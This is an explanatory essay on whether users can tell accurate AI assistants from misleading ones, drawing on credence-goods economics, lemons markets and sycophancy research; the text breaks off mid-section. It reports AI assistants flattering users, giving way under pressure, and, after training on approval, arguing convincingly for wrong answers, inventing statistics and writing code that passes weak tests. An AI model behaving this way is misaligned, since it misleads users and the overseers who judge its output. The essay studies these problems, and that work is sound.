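# Can people tell which AI tools inform them and which mislead them?

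## What does it mean for an AI tool to inform or mislead, and why is it hard to choose between them?

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program that answers questions and gives advice in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. People ask assistants about symptoms, contracts and the news, and many act on the answers. Some assistants are more accurate than others, and one that does well on one subject may do badly on another. How much the better ones help people depends partly on whether users can identify them.

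Suppose a woman sells pottery at weekends, and the tax rules where she lives let her claim either a flat allowance for small traders or her actual costs, but not both. She asks two AI assistants what to put on her return. One wrongly tells her to claim the allowance and also deduct the cost of the clay and the kiln. The other correctly tells her to claim whichever is larger. Both answers are fluent and confident, so nothing in the writing shows her which one is wrong, and she probably doesn't know the rules well enough to spot the error herself.

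An assistant informs a user when it makes her beliefs more accurate, and misleads her when it makes them less accurate. By this definition, an assistant can mislead even when nobody at the company wanted it to.

The plainest way to mislead someone is with a false statement, like the one the potter received. An assistant can also mislead by omission, even if everything it says is true. It might describe the allowance correctly but leave out that claiming it means she can't deduct her costs, which were higher this year. An answer can also be slanted by what it includes and emphasizes. It might cover both options but dwell on the merits of the one that requires paid filing software, which the assistant's maker sells. Every sentence could be accurate and she would still get a lopsided picture. An assistant can also mislead by sounding too confident. If it gets questions of this kind right seven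 times in ten but presents every answer as settled, she will be too sure of all ten. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct, so a well-calibrated assistant is right on about 70% of the answers to which it attaches 70% confidence.

Some of these faults are harder to catch than others. A reader can catch a false statement by checking one good source, but has to know the subject well to notice an omission. Detecting bad calibration takes many answers that someone has checked for accuracy, because it doesn't show in any single answer.

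### Better tools, or better choices between them

Somebody could help the potter by building assistants that get more answers right, or by helping her pick the better of the two she already has. Lukas Finnveden distinguished between these approaches in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the consequences of rapid AI progress, and it uses "epistemics" to mean how people work out what is true.

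Some of the projects Finnveden discusses are meant to improve AI systems' ability to reach the truth, preferably faster than their other abilities grow. He suggests having AI write and settle large numbers of forecasting questions, which would give developers plenty of material for training and testing. Other projects are meant to help people trust AI findings neither too little nor too much. Examples include an independent body that measures how truthful popular assistants are and certain laws on what AI systems may tell people. Finnveden spends most of the essay on building ability but insists that he considers the work on trust no less important.

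Whether anyone needs to do that work on trust depends on how well users already judge AI, which Finnveden left open in *Project ideas*, an earlier list. If they judge it well enough, builders can concentrate on quality and users will notice. If they trust it too readily by default, someone has to spell out the reasons for doubt. Finnveden proposed asking users, but warned that people are poor at predicting what would convince them.

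### When a buyer can judge what she bought

Economists approach this by sorting products according to when the buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, such as jackets, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before purchase, from experience goods, such as wine, which they judge afterwards, in use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

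*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) divides credence goods, broadly defined, into two types. With the first, the buyer sees the result but can't tell whether she got what she needed. For example, her car runs again, but she doesn't know whether it required the new part. With the second, she knows what she wants but can't tell whether she received it, as with vegetables sold as organic. Advice can have both problems.

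Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This fits the suspicion that patients who can judge a recommendation get different treatment, though doctors' families may differ from other patients in ways unrelated to knowledge.

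An assistant can fall into any of these classes, depending on the question. Its price and speed are search qualities. Code is close to a pure experience good, because the programmer runs it and it works or fails, often within a minute, though a security hole may stay hidden. A cook knows by dinner time whether a recipe was good. Advice on a lawsuit is very hard to judge, even afterwards. A client who settles because an assistant told her to will never learn what a trial would have brought, and if she fights and loses, the advice may have been bad or the case may have been hopeless. Advice on back pain is also hard to judge, since the pain may ease whatever the patient does. The potter's question lies somewhere in between, because the tax office may write to her in two years or may never look.

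This makes it easy to trust an assistant on one kind of question because it did well on another. A programmer who has watched an assistant fix forty bugs has good evidence of how well it fixes bugs but little evidence of how well it answers questions about lawsuits, yet he uses the same assistant for both.

Experiments suggest that markets work differently for credence goods than for experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people trade as buyers and sellers. The seller learned whether the buyer needed the cheap or the expensive quality, then chose which to supply and, depending on the rules, which to charge for. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier dealings made little difference to efficiency. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often supplied a quality too low to solve the buyer's problem. Liability, a rule that obliged sellers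 to provide a sufficient quality, did help. Dulleck and colleagues contrast these results with experiments on experience goods by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which reputation raised efficiency and competition raised it further. These findings may not fully apply to chatbots, whose answers aren't sold one at a time under laboratory rules. They are still a reason not to assume that reputation and competition will sort good legal advice from bad because they work for wine.

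### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) works out what happens to the sellers of good products when buyers cannot tell which products are good. Its example is the used-car market, where a "lemon" is a bad car.

A hypothetical market for tax assistants illustrates the argument. A careful assistant costs £13 a month to supply, because its maker pays specialists to check the answers, and is worth £20 to a user. A careless one costs £2 and is worth £4. Half the assistants on sale are careful. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, which is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = £12. Careful makers need £13, so they leave the market or stop paying the specialists. Once buyers realise that only careless assistants remain, they will pay at most £4. Nobody then offers a careful assistant, even though many users would have paid £15 for one.

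In general, if λ is the share of lemons, a good product is worth *u*<sub>H</sub> and a bad one *u*<sub>L</sub>, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most (1 − λ)*u*<sub>H</sub> + λ*u*<sub>L</sub>. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI systems. As λ rises, the price falls until it no longer covers the cost of a good product. Good sellers then leave, which raises λ again. In the tax example, the careful makers can stay in the market only if they start with at least 56% of it.

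In Akerlof's own model, car quality is spread evenly across the range from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars have quality *p* or lower will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer. Since that is always less than *p*, no car sells at any price.

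This is unlikely to happen with AI assistants, because many are free and a few large companies supply most of them. But a company that spends money on better answers about lawsuits will gain few users if they cannot see the improvement. It will gain more by spending on speed or working code, and it may also gain users by making its assistant flattering, which people tend to like. Companies will therefore probably provide plenty of the kinds of quality that users can see and too little of the rest.

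Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A brand lets a customer retaliate by not buying again, but only if she knows the product failed her, so brands should do more for wine than for legal advice. A guarantee on an AI tool's answers has a similar weakness, because someone must first establish that an answer was wrong. Licensing may be the closer model, because it covers doctors and lawyers, whose clients are in much the same position as the potter.

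Erlei and colleagues then tested how people behave when some of the available AI systems are lemons. Their 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group.

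Under the lemons theory, people should use AI less as lemons, or bad systems, become more common. Participants who knew nothing about the individual systems did respond to the number of lemons, but they delegated too little when lemons were rare (underreliance) and too much when lemons were common (overreliance). Practice helped only slightly. Showing each system's accuracy score helped a good deal, even though a third of the lemons also had high scores, but it helped much less when nine in ten systems were lemons. Even participants with full information delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten.

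The experiment was in some ways easier than real life. Participants learned after every round whether the decision had been correct, while the client with the lawsuit doesn't get this feedback. A real assistant that misleads people is also probably right most of the time, so it is harder to suspect than a system that is right on only 15% of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing at random. But the experiment was harder in one way, because the experimenters renewed the pool each round and nobody could get to know a particular system.

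These results differ from Akerlof's model because they show overreliance. In his model, buyers know the average quality and pay accordingly, so bad products at least sell at low prices. Buyers who overestimate the average keep using bad products, and the makers have little reason to improve them.

### Why trust may become the harder problem

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April 2026, argues that choosing between tools will matter more as building them gets easier. By its account, the main obstacle to useful truth-finding tools two years earlier was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026 the models were good enough for many such tools that nobody had yet built, so development work had become the bigger obstacle. Development gets easier too as AI systems do more of the research and programming, because anyone with enough computing power can use it to develop tools.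 Computing power then becomes scarce, which favours rich organisations. Money helps least with getting people to adopt and trust the right tools, and with finding ground truth, an independently established right answer against which to score an output.

People can check a forecast by seeing whether the event happens, and they can check code by running it. Forethought thinks this is part of why coding tools are so good. There is no such test for an explanation of a difficult concept, and people may find an explanation satisfying even if it clarifies nothing.

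This resembles the difference between experience goods and credence goods, but is not quite the same. A tax specialist could quickly check the potter's answers, but no specialist could do the same for an answer about the nature of justice or a forecast for 2060. An outside examiner can therefore help when experts can check an answer that users cannot, but not when nobody can check it.

Forethought's argument works even if AI only greatly speeds up tool development rather than doing all of it. But it does require that judging tools stay difficult while building them becomes cheap, and one could object that the same AI labour can go into testing. Forethought partly agrees, since it suggests that organisations with modest budgets and good incentives should publish evaluations, which may cost less than building tools. However, AI evaluators would also have to be tested, and it is unclear whether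 errors shrink or grow when AI systems check one another.

One of the two outcomes Forethought worries about most is epistemic misalignment, in which developers optimise a tool for something other than truth and fail to notice. Where developers have no ground truth to train on, they will use a substitute, such as whether people found the answer helpful, which can produce persuasive answers instead of true ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The underlying reason, according to Finnveden's essay for Forethought, is that it is easier to measure whether someone has changed her mind than whether she has changed it in the direction of the truth.

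The other is trust lock-in, where people keep trusting a tool that doesn't deserve it because they already rely on it. People adopt tools they trust, and wide adoption leads others to trust those tools too. Someone with an agenda could exploit this by offering a tool falsely presented as neutral. Forethought thinks a more mundane case may be more likely, in which a mediocre tool gains users before better ones exist, and then, for commercial reasons, gives answers that overstate its merits and understate its rivals'. Unlike an ordinary product, an assistant can influence whether people replace it, because those who consult it about what to believe may well also ask it which assistant to use.

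Lock-in is less likely because switching to another assistant takes only a minute. But a user needs a reason to switch, and with credence goods she may never find one. In a companion essay, Forethought grants that people who lose trust in their sources do invent new ways of checking, but fears that they will do it too slowly to keep up with AI. Its examples of self-sustaining bad thinking are mostly cults, which are an imperfect guide because they cut their members off from doubters, while a chatbot's user can easily open a rival chatbot.

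An early lead can also help a good tool. Finnveden expects that whoever fills a niche first may gain a semi-permanent advantage, which he considers a reason to start trustworthy institutions soon. Forethought adds that some tool will get the lead in any case, so people who worry about lock-in should not leave building these tools to people who don't. Its main safeguard is to make tools open to audit, so that there is a record that can settle disagreements about which one deserves trust. The potter won't read that record herself, so somebody would have to read it for her, and she would need some reason to believe them.

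## Would better tools win users without outside help?

The makers of the assistant that misadvised the potter could do a lot to fix the problem by training it to admit when it isn't sure of the rule, disagree with her when she has the rule wrong, and show her the official guidance behind its answer.

Whether a model admits ignorance depends largely on how its developers score answers during training. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess then never scores worse than "I don't know", so training pushes the model towards guessing. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points from answering. The model then does better to say it doesn't know whenever *p* is below 75%. Developers can move this threshold by changing the penalty, but they can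 only score answers to questions whose right answers are known. There are plenty of such questions about tax allowances, but hardly any about how a trial would have gone if the client hadn't settled.

Even an assistant that has the right rule available may give way when a user disagrees. If the potter writes that she is fairly sure she can claim both the allowance and her costs, a sycophantic assistant, one that agrees with users more than the facts warrant, may tell her she's right. Developers can test for this by asking a question twice, changing only which answer the user seems to want. If the reply also changes, the assistant is basing its answer on the user's wishes.

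Showing evidence can mean more than adding a link. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2026), sets out three criteria an AI system should meet before people rely on it as a source of knowledge: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. Competence includes telling established fact apart from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up with change. For example, an assistant that learns of a new tax threshold should correct its other answers that depended on the old one. Falsifiability means that someone could prove the assistant wrong. The assistant should list its sources, show how it weighed the ones that conflict, and state what would make its conclusion no longer hold. An epistemically virtuous assistant behaves like an honest expert: it avoids false statements,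 admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its beliefs when new evidence comes in.

Falsifiability is hard to achieve with current methods because a model's explanation of its answer may be plausible but not match how the model produced it. Marchal and colleagues also argue that users may find an assistant unhelpful or pedantic when it volunteers a neglected consideration or a minority view, so a company that informs its users better may please them less.

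### Tools that check what people read

Builders can also leave the assistants unchanged and make separate products that check what people read. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five. One would attach notes to misleading content anywhere on the web, and another would flag misleading rhetoric sentence by sentence. The other three would trace claims to their origins, look up how reliable a public figure's past statements were, and test AI systems for faults such as bias and flattery.

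The notes would extend a feature of the social network X. Users can write a correction or missing context for a post, and X displays it if a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. In Forethought's version, an AI system drafts the note, along with a longer report for anyone who wants the sources. A second program predicts whether a broad range of readers would find the note helpful. If so, it appears in the reader's browser immediately, ideally before the misleading claim has spread, and readers' reactions later show whether the prediction was right. Forethought guesses that a tweet-length post would take about 1,000 tokens, which are word fragments that AI companies use as a unit for charging. That would cost 1 to 10 cents, a trivial amount for a post with thousands of readers.

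One weakness is that the notes have to be popular. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree gives some protection against partisan notes, but it will also block a true note that one side dislikes, and a broad majority can share a mistake.

The rhetoric tool would look for smaller faults, such as selective quotation, loaded language or a citation that doesn't support the sentence. To find them, it would break a text into its stated and implied claims and fetch the works cited. It would estimate how serious each fault is and underline only the ones worth a reader's attention, with a one-line explanation. If it also ran on chatbots' answers, it might catch the answer that steered the potter towards paid filing software without saying anything false.

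This would cost much more than the notes. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. If the tool queries a model five times per sentence and uses 1,000 tokens each time, it needs 3 million tokens for an hour's reading. Forethought estimates the cost at a dollar or more, and perhaps hundreds of dollars with the best models. Checking a widely read article once for everybody therefore makes more sense than checking everything one person reads.

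Forethought thinks both tools are technically feasible but expects adoption to be harder. The tools do the most good if they reach many people, but most people won't care enough to look for them. One solution is for social networks and browsers to build them in. Another is to sell them to experts, whose use of them would benefit everyone else, just as weather satellites improve everyone's forecast although almost nobody looks at the satellite data. Forethought also mentions a mass-market product that would protect people from manipulation much as antivirus software protects their computers. The first two approaches depend on someone other than the ordinary user wanting the tool.

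### What users reward

An assistant is different, because people already seek it out. A better one could win users by giving better answers, if users prefer them. The most prominent evidence against that preference comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026).

They first measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. A second dataset held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had voted that each of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The third dataset held 6,560 statements about harmful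 conduct, including one from someone thinking of pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Of the models' replies that took a side, 47% endorsed the action.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, having published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Each participant got either a sycophantic reply, which endorsed what they had done, or one that disapproved of it. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum, and in the third they discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat.

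| Participants | Set-up | Feeling in the right, after sycophancy | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined dispute; reply either warm or machine-like | up 62% | down 28% |
| 801 | Imagined dispute; reply supposedly from a person or from an AI | up 43% | down 21% |
| 800 | Own past conflict, live chat of eight turns | up 25% | down 10% |

The percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale. In the live chat, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by half a point. These effects were smaller than in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people already have settled views of their own quarrels. Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared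 with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither a warmer tone nor believing that the reply came from a human changed sycophancy's effect on people's judgement.

Participants also preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser's ability and integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This may be the most worrying finding for anyone who hopes that good tools will win by themselves, because someone who wants an honest assistant could choose a sycophantic one in the belief that it is honest.

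The experiments have important limits. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval, so the results don't show how much people were drawn to agreement and how much they just disliked criticism. All the participants lived in the United States. Cheng and colleagues also asked people after a single conversation whether they would return, rather than watching what they did over several months.

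*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) filled some of these gaps. Two of the researchers had also worked on the *Science* experiments. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an AI every other day or were in a control group without one. Depending on the group, the AI agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the agreeable AI found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also became nearly as willing to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family. Their intellectual humility did not measurably increase, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

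In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk briefly to all three versions, without labels, and pick one to continue with. The agreeable version got 54.6% of the choices, compared with about a third if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. In another experiment, people rated the agreeable and neutral versions about equally for practical information and new perspectives. So it seems that many users don't mistake agreement for better information but value something else more, at least when the subject is their own life.

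*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides contrary evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision problems that economists often study, such as how to divide an investment portfolio or how much money to give a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Then they chatted with an ordinary AI model or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

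The ordinary model was already somewhat sycophantic and offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it drew people who started on opposite sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate on problems with a correct solution. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would drive people further apart, and only 10% had expected it to bring them together by so much. The model probably helped because one-sided advice can still include facts and counterarguments that a person hadn't thought of. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this benefit. People also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

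These results are compatible if users like roughly the amount of flattery that assistants already give them. The sycophantic model in the *Science* experiments endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and people preferred it to one that disapproved of them. Conlon and Schwardmann started from a typical model and found no preference for more flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested both more and less sycophancy in everyday tasks. Of its four versions of an assistant, participants rated the ordinary one highest, with averages of 4.26 for trust and 4.41 for satisfaction. Two versions with added sycophancy scored lower, as did a deliberately objective one, which averaged 3.73 and 3.76. The subject probably matters too, since a person may want support in a quarrel with her sister but plain facts about her pension.

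If this is right, competition won't make assistants ever more flattering, but it won't remove the existing flattery. A company that makes its assistant more objective than its rivals' may lose some goodwill.

### How training on approval could teach a model to convince

Users' tastes affect an assistant before anyone chooses between products, because companies train models on people's judgements. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking people about millions of answers would be too slow and expensive. Finally, they adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

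People can only reward what looks right to them. Suppose a share *c* of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve of correct answers at a rate *a* and wrong ones at a rate *w*. The overall approval rate is then *ca* + (1 − *c*)*w*. If half the answers are correct, and raters approve of 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, they approve of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55% of answers overall.

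Training can raise that figure by making more answers correct or by making the wrong ones more convincing. If raters come to approve of 60% of the wrong answers, overall approval rises to 65%. To get the same gain through accuracy alone, the model would have to go from 50% correct to 83%. On a hard subject, learning to argue better for wrong answers may be much easier. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, and the developers may not notice, since they too see approval going up.

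In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer against the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

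After the models were trained, the human judges approved of the output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was hardly any more correct. The judges also became much worse at spotting mistakes. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, and from 47% to 70% in another, where the reward model had learned from the votes of ordinary chatbot users. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

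The judges' comments suggested how this happened. Before training, the reading model often defended a wrong answer with an irrelevant quotation or contradicted itself halfway through. After training, it argued consistently and sometimes invented statistics as support. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests a judge was likely to try. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

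However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, but during training the reading model got only about the first 482, which usually didn't contain the answer. The reward model didn't get the passage at all. So the reading model usually had to guess, and the reward model could only score how good the argument sounded. When the critics reran the original training, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

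They then repeated one of the reading experiments with full passages for both models, using a newer model that had room for longer texts and letting it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they kept the newer set-up but cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower, though it still didn't fall during training as it had in the original. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original fall.

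Wen and colleagues stood by their conclusion. They replied that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that keeping the passage from the reward model imitates real supervisors, who have no time to read long documents. The second point has some merit, but a supervisor who skims a document can judge answers about it better than one who never sees it. The original paper had also presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

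Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human judges, so the finding that people were worse at catching those particular models' mistakes still stands. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either. They found that about 30% of its problem descriptions had lost their endings, but said they would be somewhat surprised if flaws of this kind explained most of the effect there. But the experiments no longer provide good evidence that well-run training has this result, or of how large the effect would be.

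The bugs also left the model without the information to get the answer right and the grader without the information to notice when it was wrong, so training could improve only the argument. Something similar may happen outside the laboratory, for example with questions about whether to settle a lawsuit.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their own users' feedback. In a typical RLHF project, paid raters follow instructions, whereas a user who presses a thumbs-up button may only mean that she enjoyed the answer.

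A well-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

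The update reached users on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm or dismiss their doubts. Managers gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behaviour problems,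 even when users' ratings looked good.

This is the company's own account, and the company calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment. But it fits the argument about approval well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". People may like an answer when they read it but think less of the assistant after a week of similar ones. If so, a company that measures satisfaction over a longer period would have better reasons to limit flattery. But this helps only if users eventually notice the fault, which the potter may never do.

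### What companies gain from accuracy

The same episode gives some reason for optimism, since the company withdrew the update within days. Flattery that crude is easy to notice, and a company that wants people to rely on its assistant has good reason to remove it. More recent measurements suggest that companies can limit sycophancy, though they have not eliminated it.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0, slightly above where it started.

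*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models in September 2026, in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing for a favourable answer. In one example, a worker anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. A model failed if any of its five replies gave way without good reason, flattered the user or otherwise went beyond the evidence. Failure rates ranged from 26% for xAI's Grok 4.6 and 27% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 64% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of the eight failed in about half the conversations or more. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of them.

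These figures don't show how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, where possible, kept those that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. This selection may have raised DeepSeek's failure rate more than the others'. An AI model did the scoring, although it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates, and it shows that companies differ a good deal.

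Developers can also suppress much of this behaviour with written instructions, without retraining the models. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini's failure rate fell from 64% to 7% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27% to 3%. But the models' replies became colder. They more often ignored or misdescribed what users had said about their feelings, and on a separate set of conversations that tested for this, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42%. Without any special instructions, Grok had the lowest rate of sycophancy and was also by far the coldest model.

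A company might therefore worry that an accurate assistant will drive people away, but much of that loss may be avoidable. A third set of instructions told models to be warm as well as firm. It reduced sycophancy by about half or more in the four models that received it, and did not make them any colder. But Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, and no real users rated the replies, so the study doesn't show whether people like such an assistant as much as one that simply agrees with them.

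Sycophancy is also only one way to mislead people. An assistant can be friendly and firm and still get the tax rules wrong. Its maker profits from correcting such errors only if customers notice, as programmers do with code. A business that buys access for thousands of employees can also afford to test several assistants before it signs a contract. Even ordinary users respond to how useful they find AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more eager to get AI help with the kinds of problem where they later found it useful. These customers give companies a commercial reason to improve accuracy, and some of the improvement will reach other users of the same model.

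There are also commercial reasons why better tools might not win. Forethought points out that companies may gain more from increasing use of a product than from making it more helpful, and that they might eventually try to influence users' opinions subtly, as advertisers do. Companies also lose very little from mistakes that users don't notice. If the tax office does write to the potter in two years, the company will probably have replaced the model that misadvised her, and she may not remember which assistant she asked.

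## Can users tell from their own experience which assistant is more accurate?

A user could try to find out which of two assistants is more accurate by using both and counting their mistakes. Suppose one is right 95% of the time and the other 90%. Somebody who asks each of them ten questions a day will get about one wrong answer every two days from the first and one a day from the second.

She could easily miss this difference if she checked only a few answers. If she checked 20 from each assistant, there would be a 17% chance that the more accurate one made more mistakes, and a 21% chance of a tie.

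### How many answers a fair comparison takes

Statisticians commonly set two standards for such a comparison. If the assistants are equally accurate, she should wrongly conclude that they differ only 5% of the time (the significance level). If they differ as much as these two do, she should detect it 80% of the time (the power). When she puts separate questions to each assistant, the number of checked answers she needs from each is

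*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies, *m* is their average, and 1.96 and 0.842 come from the two standards. With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90, the part in square brackets is 0.730 + 0.312 = 1.042. Squaring that and dividing by 0.05² gives about 435, the number of answers a user would need to check from each assistant.

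Few people check everything they read. If the user checks one answer in twenty, she needs about 8,700 answers from each assistant, or 17,400 in all, to tell which is more accurate. At ten questions a day, that takes nearly five years, and the companies will have replaced both models long before then.

A user choosing between two cheap products may not need to be very certain which is more accurate, and large differences take fewer checked answers to detect. She would need to check about 36 answers from each assistant to tell one that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. Telling 99% from 98% would take about 2,300 from each, even though the less accurate assistant makes twice as many mistakes. As assistants improve, users will therefore find it harder to rank them by experience.

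Putting the same questions to both assistants helps a user compare them, because otherwise one may get the harder questions. Suppose both fail on the same 3% of questions, the better one alone fails on another 2%, and the worse one alone fails on another 7%. The user then needs about 280 questions to tell which is more accurate. She doesn't have to check the answers on which the two agree, since those are either both right or both wrong and don't help her choose. The assistants will disagree on at most 12% of the questions, which leaves about 34 to check. If their mistakes are unrelated, she needs about 440 questions but still avoids most of the checking. She does have to ask every question twice and recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

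### Mistakes that users don't notice

These calculations assume that a check always shows whether an answer is correct. In everyday use, people mostly judge an answer by reading it, so they count only the mistakes they notice.

Suppose someone uses two assistants. Assistant A gets 10% of questions wrong, and she notices 80% of its mistakes. Assistant B gets 15% wrong, but she notices only 40% of its mistakes. She therefore sees mistakes in 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of A's answers and 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% of B's, so B seems more accurate to her even though it is less accurate. More experience won't correct this. After 10,000 answers from each, she will have noticed about 800 mistakes by A and 600 by B, and she will be very sure that B is more accurate.

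B makes 1.5 times as many mistakes as A, so B looks more accurate whenever the share of its mistakes she notices is less than two-thirds of the share she notices for A. Differences of that size are plausible. In the flawed experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges caught 59% of the reading model's mistakes before it was trained on approval and 35% after. The gap can also come from what she asks. If she uses A for spreadsheet formulas and B for questions about her lease, she will notice A's mistakes within minutes but may never notice B's.

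She will also mistake some right answers for wrong ones. If she does this with 5% of A's right answers, she adds 4.5 percentage points to its apparent error rate, more than half as much as she added by catching real mistakes.

### Can people sense that an answer is wrong?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well 301 Americans could tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics and world history, and others were trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

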